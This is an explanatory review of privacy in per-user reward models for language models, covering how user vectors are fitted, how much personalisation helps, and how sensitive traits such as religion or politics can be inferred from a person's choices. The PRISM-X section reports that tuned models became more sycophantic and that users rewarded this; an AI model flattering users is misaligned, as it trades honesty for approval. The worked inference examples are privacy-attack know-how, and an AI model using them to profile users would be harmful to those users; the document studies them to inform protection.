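# Privacy in per-user reward models for language models: what they reveal and how they can be protected

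## How a reward model is fitted to one person

A per-user reward model scores a language model's answers by how much one particular person is likely to prefer them. Developers use these scores to adapt a chatbot or writing assistant to its user, so that the same system can answer one person in two sentences and explain every step to another. Fitting the model requires records of the person's past preferences. Those records, and the numbers fitted to them, can reveal information about religion, health or politics that the person never meant to disclose. The privacy questions are who can access that information and how much personalisation a developer must give up to protect it.

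Fitting a reward model to one person extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for turning a language model trained on raw text into a helpful assistant. In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer, and then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often cannot fully explain why they prefer one behaviour to another, but that comparisons bring out their criteria indirectly. This helps with personalisation but creates a privacy problem, because a choice can expose a criterion that the person would not have put into words.

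A preference signal is a record that someone preferred one answer over another. It need not come from an explicit choice. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, counts engagement, edits and the flow of a conversation as feedback, along with ratings and corrections.

### From comparisons to a score

Most personalised reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

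P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so rewards of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0, as Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*.

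Fitting a reward model means inferring rewards from a person's choices. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard rule, which is to find the parameters that minimize the sum of log(1 + e^(−gap)) over all recorded choices, where the gap is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. A choice adds almost nothing to the sum if the model predicts it with confidence, and a lot if the model gets it badly wrong.

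### Why one reward model averages disagreement away

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's choices and fits a single reward function. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses, A and B, and 60 of them choose A. Fitting the reward function minimises −60 log p − 40 log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of choosing A, and the minimum is at p = 0.6. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Liu, 2024) proves that, in general, a pooled reward model that is free to take any form reproduces the vote share, and compares this result to majority voting. A language model trained against that score will lean towards A for everybody, including the 40 people who chose B.

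When users are evenly split, the score gives no guidance. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. Their preferences cancel out, so both answers get about the same reward and neither user gets what they want. Barreto and colleagues consider a 51% to 49% split. A system that always gives the more popular answer disappoints 49% of its users every time, while one that gives each answer in proportion to its support disappoints every user about half the time.

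The error is also larger for the minority. If 80% of raters choose A with probability 0.9 and the other 20% choose it with probability 0.1, the pooled probability is 0.74, which is off by 0.16 for the majority and 0.64 for the minority. Li and colleagues showed that the minority's error grows as the majority gets larger. Poddar and colleagues simulated an extreme case with two users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty. On pairs where the two disagreed, a single reward model predicted their choices with about 50% accuracy, no better than chance.

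Barreto and colleagues show that when users agree, telling them apart brings no benefit and generally raises the amount of training data required. A per-user reward model is therefore useful only to the extent that users disagree.

### Shared features and a user vector

Fitting a complete reward model to each person separately would remove the averaging, but it typically takes thousands of data points per person, according to Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Hardly anyone will answer thousands of questions to set up an assistant. Three research groups arrived at nearly the same way around this in 2025: LoRe (low-rank reward modelling), PReF (personalisation via reward factorisation) and Reward Feature Models. All three write one person's reward as a weighted sum,

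r(answer) = w₁φ₁(answer) + w₂φ₂(answer) + … ,

where the φ's are shared features, the same for all users, and the w's are the user vector, a short list of numbers for one person. The procedure has four steps.

1. Many people compare pairs of answers, and the developer stores each choice with an identifier for the person who made it.
2. The developer fits the shared features and all these people's vectors together, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
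3. The developer freezes the features.
4. A new person answers a few comparisons, and the developer fits only that person's vector.

The last step is ordinary logistic regression, a well-understood problem in which any local optimum is also a global one. It needs so little computation that, as Barreto and colleagues remark, it can run locally while the more demanding training of the features stays on central machines.

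Take three features: brevity, formality and religious framing. A person has the user vector (0.8, −0.2, 1.5). Answer A is somewhat shorter than answer B, equally formal, and puts its advice in religious terms where B does not, so the feature difference between them is (0.5, 0, 1.0). The reward gap is

0.8 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × 0 + 1.5 × 1.0 = 1.9,

and σ(1.9) is 0.87, a predicted 87% chance that this person picks A. Brevity alone would have given a gap of 0.4 and a probability of 60%. Now give a second person the same vector, except that the last number is −1.5. The gap becomes −1.1 and the probability 25%. A pooled model fitted to these two people would predict 56% and lose nearly everything that distinguishes them. The number that restores the distinction is also the sensitive one. Anybody who sees the 1.5 and knows what the third feature measures has evidence about the person's religion, though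 not proof, since people can like religious framing for other reasons.

The religious feature is a made-up example. Learned features have no names, and a user vector means little to someone who does not have the features that go with it. But the features are easy to name. Shenfeld and colleagues collected the answers that scored highest and lowest on each feature, asked GPT-4 to describe the contrast, and got labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Their training data came from simulated users with seven stylistic attributes, so one would expect stylistic features. A religious feature would presumably emerge only where the prompts touch on religion and the raters disagree about it.

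In LoRe the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so the vector in the example could occur only in the other two designs. Bose and colleagues fitted new users from 9 comparisons each in a simulated population, from 50 each for real annotators of Reddit summaries, and from just under 4 each in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participants from 75 countries. For Reward Feature Models, Barreto and colleagues found that about 30 comparisons sufficed, and they also tested with 10, using synthetic users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text. PReF needs 10 to 20 comparisons because it selects them so that each answer reveals as much as possible about the person. Each round, it presents the pair whose outcome is most uncertain under the current estimate of the vector, and 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. In a trial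 with 28 volunteers, Shenfeld and colleagues learned each vector from 15 answers.

The shared features also need data, and adding raters helps them more than collecting more answers from each rater. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on the prediction error that shrinks towards zero as the number of raters grows, but levels off at a fixed value if the same raters answer more questions. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest with one comparison from each of as many raters as possible, which gives a provider a statistical reason to collect a little feedback from many people.

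### Inferred variables and learned starting points

Variational Preference Learning uses a neural network called an encoder instead of fitting a vector to each new person. The encoder takes a few of the person's answered comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a latent variable z, a list of numbers representing the unobserved circumstances that shape the person's choices. For privacy purposes, z is equivalent to a user vector. The reward function scores each answer together with a value of z drawn from that distribution. Poddar and colleagues train the encoder and the reward function jointly, so that z helps to predict the person's other choices while staying close to a common prior distribution. They liken the deployed version to a survey in which a new user answers two to eight questions from a known list. This low number calls for some caution because their language experiments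 had only two or four types of user, and the encoder only had to identify the user's type. When plotted in two dimensions, the inferred values of z formed clusters that matched the types.

Lee and colleagues combine the encoder with shared features. Their encoder infers a distribution for the person. Each feature corresponds to one of a fixed set of shared distributions, and its weight depends on the distance between that distribution and the person's. The wider the person's distribution, the less certain the estimate.

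Meta Reward Modeling keeps the weighted sum but changes where the fitting starts. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) repeatedly simulate the arrival of a new user during training. They take one user, move the weights one step using a tenth of that user's comparisons, and test the result on the rest. They then adjust the common starting weights and the shared features so that the single step would have worked better. Users whose choices the adjusted model still predicts badly count more in this correction. A new user's vector is then w = w₀ − α∇L(w₀), where w₀ is the learned starting point, ∇L is the slope of the loss on the new user's choices, and α sets the step size. The tests used 50 comparisons per new user for the Reddit summaries and about three dialogues per new user for PRISM. The researchers used only two shared features, so each person's vector had two numbers.

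### One adapter per user

A more expressive option gives each person an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed model. The usual form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a large weight matrix W and trains only B and A. Still, Cai and colleagues argue that user-specific parameters trained from scratch on a few choices overfit, meaning that they memorise those choices and predict new ones poorly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, reduce the problem by sharing one B matrix across the whole population and giving each person their own A.

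Adapters trained for different users can share much of their structure. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) found that 32 directions learned from one group of users captured between 54% and 68% of the squared size of other users' adapter updates, while random directions captured less than 1%. They then replaced a private adapter of 4.19 million parameters with eight numbers per person that steer shared components. Their systems learn from a user's past inputs and outputs and adapt the language model directly, without comparisons or a reward model, so the result applies to per-user reward models only by analogy.

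Other designs from 2026 also reduce the size of the personal part or the computation needed to produce it. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) infers a preference vector from a few interactions and uses it to modulate LoRA matrices that all users share. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues consider gradient training of an adapter on a phone computationally prohibitive. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026), they instead use a network that generates the adapter from examples of the user's writing. A short code is easy to keep on a phone and to delete, but it is also easy to copy, and in the worked example one number was enough to suggest a religion.

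| Design | What belongs to one person | Comparisons from a new person |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe (Bose and colleagues) | Non-negative weights on shared features | 9, 50 or just under 4, depending on the dataset |
| PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Weights on shared features | 10 to 20, selected by the system |
| Reward Feature Models (Barreto and colleagues) | Weights on shared features | About 30 |
| Variational Preference Learning (Poddar and colleagues) | A latent variable | 2 to 8 |
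| Meta Reward Modeling (Cai and colleagues) | Weights one step from a learned start | 50, or about three dialogues |
| Separate model per user | All trained weights | Typically thousands |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods. Those for LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling show how much data each test supplied, not how much the method needs, and simulated users are more consistent than real ones.

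### What can leak, and to whom

Four things in such a system can reveal information about a person. The raw choices are the most direct, because each record contains a prompt, two answers and a mark showing which answer the person preferred, and the prompt may be confidential. The user vector or adapter condenses many choices into a few numbers. Training updates are the corrections that a device or server computes from new choices. The personalised answers reflect the person's preferences to anyone who reads them.

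A single update to the user vector can reveal information about the choice that produced it. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, one choice moves the vector in proportion to (1 − σ(gap)) times the feature difference. When the person in the example picks answer A, that product is 0.13 × (0.5, 0, 1.0), or (0.065, 0, 0.13). Someone who receives those three numbers and knows the features can tell that the chosen answer was shorter and more religious than the rejected one, even if neither text left the phone.

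Six parties might see some of this. The provider of an ordinary cloud service holds all four. An insider is an employee or contractor who abuses legitimate access to the provider's systems, and a thief is an outsider who copies data from them. Other users can't access anyone's records, but they receive answers from a model whose shared features were formed partly from other people's choices. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect an output, addresses this route among others. An aggregation server combines the updates that devices send in after training locally. The last party is someone holding the device, such as a partner, an employer or a border officer, who can read the personalised answers and perhaps extract the stored weights.

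These parties can use the material in four ways. Trait inference means predicting a personal attribute, such as religion or health, that the person did not state. Membership inference means deciding whether the training data included a given record, or any data from a given person. Reconstruction means recovering the content of the original records from a model, its weights or its updates. Re-identification means attaching a name to unnamed records or weights, usually by matching them against facts already known about someone.

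The US standards institute NIST includes membership inference, data reconstruction, property inference and model extraction among the privacy attacks in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). Re-identification also matters here because of the first step in fitting shared features. Barreto and colleagues require only "non-identifying" rater IDs, but even an ID without a name links all of one person's choices, and the longer that list grows, the fewer people it could belong to.

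## How much personalisation improves answers

Protecting preference data usually makes personalisation less accurate, so the benefit of personalisation limits how much accuracy a safeguard can sacrifice. Researchers measure that benefit in several ways, and their results disagree widely. The usual measure, how well a reward model predicts people's choices, is a poor guide to whether those people get better answers.

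### Predicting choices and writing answers

Researchers measure prediction accuracy by holding back some of a person's comparisons and counting how often the model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Random guessing would be right half the time. A harder test uses people whose data wasn't used to train the shared features. Researchers fit each new person's vector on a few comparisons and test it on the rest, which is closer to what happens when somebody signs up for a service.

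No model can predict a person's preferences with 100% accuracy, because people contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This limits a model's accuracy to between 68% and 80%, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across the comparisons. If people pick their favourite with probability 0.8 in every comparison, two sessions agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, and a perfect model is right 80% of the time. If they are certain about 36% of the comparisons and choose at random in the rest, the sessions also agree 68% of the time, but the best possible model is right only 68% of the time.

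Researchers also need to judge the text that a personalised model writes, which prediction accuracy doesn't cover. They can ask people to rate the text without knowing which model wrote it, or compare it with something the user wrote. The comparison usually counts shared words, as in the ROUGE-1 score, which runs from 0 to 100.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether good prediction leads to good writing. They used reward-guided decoding, which personalises the output without retraining the language model for each user. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the system takes the likeliest tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

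log π(token) + λ · r(token),

where π is the language model's probability for the token, r is the personalised reward for the text with that token added, and λ sets how much the reward counts. The researchers also defined policy accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which this combined score, added up over the whole answer, is higher for the chosen answer.

A reward model can rank answers correctly and still leave the output unchanged. Suppose token A has a log-probability of −1 and token B −3, and the reward model correctly scores B 0.1 higher for this person. With λ = 1 the system still writes A, because 0.1 is too small to close the gap of 2. Another problem is that most reward models learn from complete answers, while decoding needs scores for unfinished ones. This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, since a reward model designed to score single tokens had the same trouble.

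One test used Reddit summaries, with users who each preferred one of two simple styles. LoRe correctly predicted 82.6% of new users' choices, and a design with a small network for each user predicted 76.8%. When the two methods guided a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, their policy accuracies were 81.0% and 55.1%. Across all the methods, the rank correlation between prediction accuracy and policy accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.31 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation).

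The reward models' accuracy had an even weaker link to the quality of the written output. Rezk and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write titles for research abstracts and compared them with the authors' own titles. A pooled reward model predicted 85.0% of choices and LoRe 65.6%, yet the titles they guided scored 45.96 and 45.97 for word overlap. Without any reward model, the score was 45.46. Putting retrieved examples of the author's past choices into the prompt raised it to 48.90, but that method needs the raw records every time it writes. Some earlier evaluations missed this weak link because they used the same reward model to guide the text and to judge it. By that test, the pooled model improved 99.9% of the titles.

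Titles are a narrow test, and Rezk and colleagues did not train a separate language model for each user. But Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, found a similar gap with other methods. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on a benchmark made from PRISM, and then by the quality of the answers each one helped produce. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.09 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.14 when it was used to train the language model. With their own benchmark, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, which are hard to distinguish from zero with only six models.

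Personalisation may be able to improve answers more than current reward models do. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) sampled many answers to each prompt and selected the one closest to what the user had written. The match kept improving as they drew more samples, while selection with general-purpose reward models stopped yielding better answers early on. No real system can select this way, since it requires the user's own text, but the result shows that the samples included well-matched answers.

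### What real users preferred

The main source of human data is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants first gave their age, ethnicity, religion and other demographics in a survey, wrote instructions for how an AI should behave, and described their values. They then chatted about anything they liked, about their values, or about something controversial. In each conversation, they rated opening answers from up to four models on a slider and continued with the model they had rated highest. A pseudonymous ID links every rating to the person's profile. The sample leans towards White, Western and educated people, and all participants speak English.

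Personalised reward models have done poorly on these data. Rezk and colleagues found that a pooled reward model was 64.5% accurate on the full set of new users' choices, while the best personalised one was 62.7% accurate. They attribute such failures partly to published code that did not reproduce the reported results and to earlier papers that left out a pooled baseline. On a related benchmark drawn partly from PRISM, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 65.2% for the best of the methods it compares, averaged over groups of similar users.

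In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, to try models trained on their old ratings. Each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

- a base model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters;
- the same model tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings;
- the same model tuned with a personal component for each participant;
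- a model that received a description of the participant in its prompt.

Tuning used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about per-user reward models, although the personal component is built much like a user vector.

Participants rated the individually tuned model 5.78 points out of 100 above the base model and the pooled model 4.33 points above it. The 1.46-point difference between the two tuned models (calculated before rounding) was statistically significant in the ratings, but not when participants ranked the four models after their conversations. Participants would have paid 43 cents a week more for the individually tuned model than for the base model, and 33 cents more for the pooled one.

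This was partly because people preferred longer answers. Both tuned models wrote longer answers, and each extra 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that people chose it. After adjusting for length, the individually tuned model still had an advantage over the base model, but the pooled model lost much more of its advantage. Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, which people rewarded.

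Describing the user in the prompt scored 3.61 points lower than no personalisation. The average rating was 52 among participants whose prompt gave only their demographics, and 59 among those whose prompt also included a GPT-4o summary of their self-written instructions, past conversations and ratings. Individual tuning averaged 65. The experiment did not test self-descriptions separately. The descriptions were probably still current, since 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 instructions still reflected their preferences. The prompted models wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of why their ratings were lower.

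Kirk and colleagues caution that prompting probably works better with the strongest models, but the evidence from newer models is mixed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to questions they had asked in the past. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers with and without access to the person's memories. When the models had ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the models were told to use memories as often as possible, the gap widened to 34.6% against 49.3%. These figures don't describe everyday use, because the researchers had selected pairs in which the memories made a large difference.

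The small gap between individual and pooled tuning may be specific to this experiment. People with different tastes also ask about different things, so a pooled model can learn some personal preferences from the prompt alone. Participants who returned to their old topics may have received partly personalised answers even from the pooled model.

### When users differ enough

How much personalisation helps depends on the users. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. It defines the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and how consistently people agree with themselves. When users disagreed strongly, as in a dataset of simulated users with deliberately opposed tastes, the methods differed by up to 36%. But among five real annotators of Reddit summaries, who disagreed on 49% of pairs, almost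 every method did about as well as the pooled model.

Learning from all users together improved accuracy by up to 6% over training a separate reward model for each person. But an average can hide who benefits. In one dataset of eight simulated users, the majority vote matched one user's choices only 33% of the time. For this user, the pooled model did poorly, a separate model did well, and the best shared method was only partly successful. A privacy safeguard that makes everyone's model more like the average would reduce accuracy most for this user while barely changing the overall score.

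Disagreement among users also affects how efficiently a developer can learn the shared features. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves that the user vectors must together cover every direction in feature space that could change which answer is best. This condition holds if the average of wwᵀ over all users, where w is a user vector, has full rank, meaning that every direction affects at least some users' preferences.

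If all users weight brevity and formality equally, with vectors such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), their choices depend only on the sum of the two features, so no amount of their data will let a model learn the features separately. Adding one user with the vector (1, −1) is enough to make this possible, but that user is also the easiest to single out.

When the condition holds, the total reward lost through wrong recommendations stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, but when it fails, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Kang's proofs assume that every user has a clear favourite answer, and the experiments are simulations, so it is unknown which real populations meet the condition.

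### The gain at stake

If the drawbacks of protecting individual data are too great, a provider can use a pooled model instead, so the gain a safeguard can remove is the difference between the two columns of results below. The personalised column shows the best model trained on individual preferences in each test. It excludes prompts with retrieved examples, which scored 48.90 on the research titles, about 3 points above the pooled model. A safeguard that kept the raw records out of the prompt would remove that gain too.

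| Test | Measure | Pooled | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-X, 530 people (Kirk and colleagues) | Rating points above the base model | 4.33 | 5.78 |
| PRISM, new users (Rezk and colleagues) | Choices predicted | 64.5% | 62.7% |
| Research titles, 7-billion-parameter model (Rezk and colleagues) | Word overlap | 45.96 | 45.97 |
| Reddit summaries with a simple style difference, new users (Rezk and colleagues) | Choices predicted | 73.7% | 87.0% |
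| The same summaries, 1.7-billion-parameter model (Rezk and colleagues) | Policy accuracy | 60.3% | 81.0% |

In PRISM-X, a safeguard that lowered ratings by 1.5 points would erase all of the benefit of individual tuning but leave most of the benefit of pooled tuning. On the Reddit summaries, a safeguard could lower prediction accuracy by 13 points before the pooled model was as accurate.

### Role-played users

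Many tests of personalisation use a language model to play the user, which is weak evidence about individuals. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics, self-written instructions and values. Averaged over all participants, the simulated preferences for the four models correlated almost perfectly with the real ones. But when GPT-4o read a participant's actual conversations, it identified that person's favourite model only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 68.8% for the participants' own ratings. It also put the pooled model ahead of the individually tuned one. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it identified the favourite only 32.3% of the time.

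The order of the options had a large effect on GPT-4o's rankings. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as best in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last as best in 7.2%. People chose the model in each of the four positions as best between 23% and 29% of the time.

More detailed descriptions may not fix this. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), detailed personas produced much the same preferences as featureless ones. Results can also depend too much on wording. In one of six comparisons in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), paraphrasing the persona's description overturned the result, and the share of judgements that changed with the order of the answers rose from 49% to 73%. Automatic judges can also overrate personalisation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a GPT-5.2 judge chose the answer that used memories in 67% of clear-cut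 comparisons, while users chose it in 45%.

Role-played data poses a further problem for privacy research because it can leave out the conversations in which a preference is most likely to be sensitive. In PRISM-X, the simulated participants tended to discuss standard policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only the real participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK.

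## Inferring sensitive traits from a person's choices

People of different faiths and politics often want different answers from a chatbot about abortion or immigration, so anyone who holds a record of the answers a person preferred can try to infer that person's faith or politics. Research on Facebook Likes, film ratings and similar data shows that inferring traits from choices can work well, but the evidence for choices between chatbot answers is indirect.

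### What counts as an inference

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) formally defines trait inference from text. Each user has written some text and has a true value for each of several attributes, such as age or location. The attacker gives the text to a language model with a prompt chosen to get as many attributes right as possible. The same definition covers preference signals if a list of comparisons replaces the text.

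Accuracy at inferring a trait means little without a baseline. If 90% of a population lacks the trait, guessing "no" for everyone is right 90% of the time but reveals nothing about any individual. A person's choices reveal a trait only to the extent that they move the estimate for that person away from the trait's share of the population.

Memorisation is a different problem. A model has memorised a record if training on that record changes how the model handles it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset. For each comparison, they calculated how much more probability the model gave to the person's actual choice when the comparison was in the training data than when it was left out.

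A sensitive trait can be inferred from a person's choices even if their own record never mentions it. The link between choices and religion, for example, comes from other people who disclosed their religion, so the inference would still be possible if every sentence in which the target names their faith were deleted. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a chatbot's memory, which holds facts extracted from what a user wrote, and its inferences, which go beyond what the user stated. In the paper's example, a woman asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, and the chatbot can infer something about her health and her relationship with her manager.

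### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose 10% of people hold a trait, so the odds that a random person holds it are 1 to 9. Holders pick a certain kind of answer 60% of the time and everyone else picks it 50% of the time. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the choices = odds before × the product of P(choice | holder) / P(choice | non-holder) over all choices.

Suppose the initial estimate that a person has a sensitive trait is 10%, and that people with the trait pick a certain answer 60% of the time, while people without it pick that answer 50% of the time. Each time the person picks that answer, the odds that they have the trait are multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Each time they pick the other answer, the odds are multiplied by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A typical person with the trait picks the first answer in 30 of 50 choices, which multiplies the odds by 1.2³⁰ × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 2.74 and raises the estimate from 10%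 to about 23%. After 200 choices in the same proportions, the odds have been multiplied by about 56, and the estimate is about 86%. A typical person without the trait picks each answer half the time, so their estimate falls to about 4% after 50 choices and 0.2% after 200.

A charged prompt reveals the trait in far fewer comparisons. If 80% of holders and 30% of others prefer a certain answer, a typical holder picks it in eight of ten such comparisons. The likelihood ratios multiply to (0.8/0.3)⁸ × (0.2/0.7)² ≈ 209, which raises the estimate to about 96%. On average, one of these choices provides as much evidence about a holder as 27 of the weaker ones.

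Multiplying the ratios assumes that the choices are independent among holders of the trait, and also among non-holders. Real choices break this assumption. A person who likes short answers will repeatedly pick the shorter one, and if holders like brevity slightly more often than others do, those choices mostly repeat one weak clue. If the 200 choices came in groups of four that always went the same way, they would carry only as much evidence as 50, and the correct estimate would be 23%. An observer who overlooked the repetition would still calculate 86%. Comparisons on many different topics therefore tend to reveal more than the same number on one topic.

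The observer also has to know the 60% and the 50%, which normally requires data from people who disclosed the trait. This is simple on Facebook, because thousands of people like the same page. In a chatbot, nearly every prompt and pair of answers is new, so nobody can count how people with the trait chose between those two answers. The observer has to describe the answers by features they share with other answers, such as length or religious framing, and learn how people with the trait respond to those features. The shared features of a personalised reward model can be used for this.

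### Likes, votes and ratings

The best-known evidence is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). The researchers studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes, 170 each on average, through an app that also offered personality tests. They built a table of users and Likes and compressed each person's row into 100 numbers. They then fitted a regression to predict each trait from those numbers and tested it on people left out of the fitting. For traits with two values, they took random pairs of people, one from each group, and measured how often the model's scores put the pair in the correct order. Guessing would score 50%.

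| Groups compared | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| African American and Caucasian American | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Gay and straight women | 75% |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 65% to 73% |
| Parents separated or together when the user was 21 | 60% |

Few of these predictions relied on users openly stating the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model depended mostly on popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, that were each only weakly informative. Some links had no obvious explanation. For example, liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. A single random Like was enough for better-than-chance prediction, and each further Like added less than the one before.

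Like a per-user reward model, the method reduces each person's many choices to a short list of numbers. But Facebook users picked pages from everything on the site, and a page's name often identifies a subculture, whereas a chatbot user chooses between two answers on the same subject. The average comparison probably reveals less than the average Like, so these percentages are better read as what preference data can reveal under favourable conditions than as a forecast for reward models.

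In the Danish study *Parsimonious data*, Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2017) asked people which of nine parties they would vote for and linked 659 of them to their Likes on posts by politicians and parties. A person's most recent political Like alone predicted the party correctly 43.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for a model using 19 survey features, including demographics and core political values. Using all of a person's political Likes over two years raised accuracy to 60.9%, or 70.8% among the 468 people with at least seven such Likes. Adding the survey answers to the full history of Likes barely helped.

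Liking a politician's post comes close to declaring a party, so this result carries over only to comparisons on political topics. It also covers only people who had liked such posts, who were 23% of Danes. Still, a chatbot that asks users which of two answers about immigration is better could collect a similar signal without asking about their politics.

Less obvious traits, such as income, can also be partly inferred. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) studied 2,623 Americans and found a correlation of up to 0.43 between their actual income and the income predicted from Likes and status updates. The Facebook data added information beyond demographic variables. Likes are choices but status updates are text, so choices alone account for only part of this result.

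*What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) reviewed 327 studies that predicted 14 attributes from online traces. Accuracy for gender often reached 80% or more. The studies covered the attributes very unevenly. Gender appeared in 241 papers, 105 of them from one series of competitions, while health appeared in nine, religion in eight and sexual orientation in seven. Most of the gender papers used language data, and only three used Facebook Likes. The review is strong evidence that some traits can be inferred from some traces, but it provides much less evidence about the most sensitive traits or about inference from choices.

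Recommender systems are a closer match to per-user reward models. They often learn one short vector for each user and one for each item and multiply the two to predict a rating, just as a reward model can apply a user vector to shared features. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual attack, in which the attacker trains a classifier on the profiles of users who have disclosed a trait and applies it to someone who has not. Earlier researchers had predicted gender this way from film ratings alone. Feng and colleagues also note that the learned vectors can encode such traits even when the training data never mention them. A rating resembles a comparison more than a Like does, because it can express dislike. But many users rate the same films, whereas chatbot users rarely judge the same answers.

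Research on annotators, the people who label text for machine learning, is closer still to reward models because it deals with judgements about text. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2023) represents each annotator by the average of learned vectors for the labels that person gave. In a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, who labelled about 41 texts each, these representations form clusters. The paper divides the annotators into five groups and finds that the prevalent demographics differ between groups.

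That finding is suggestive but limited. Deng and colleagues did not measure how accurately they could predict an individual annotator's traits, and this was their only large dataset with public demographics. The dataset came from research on age bias, and one of its texts is about discrimination against older people, so some items may have worked like charged prompts.

Two studies of questionnaire data differ on how much a person's answers reveal about their demographics. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) found that annotators' answers to seemingly harmless survey questions predicted their race and gender well above chance. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), a language model tried to reconstruct people's demographics from descriptions of their values. Its average accuracy ranged from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in the UK, and country was the easiest attribute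 to recover. General values may be too abstract to identify most traits, while answers about particular experiences are more specific.

### What conversations reveal

In ordinary chatbot use, a preference signal comes with the user's own words, which may reveal more than the choice does. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that in common research datasets the prompts are public and a model wrote the answers, so only the choice can expose an annotator's judgements or attributes. If the prompts are also sensitive, they need protection as well as the choice.

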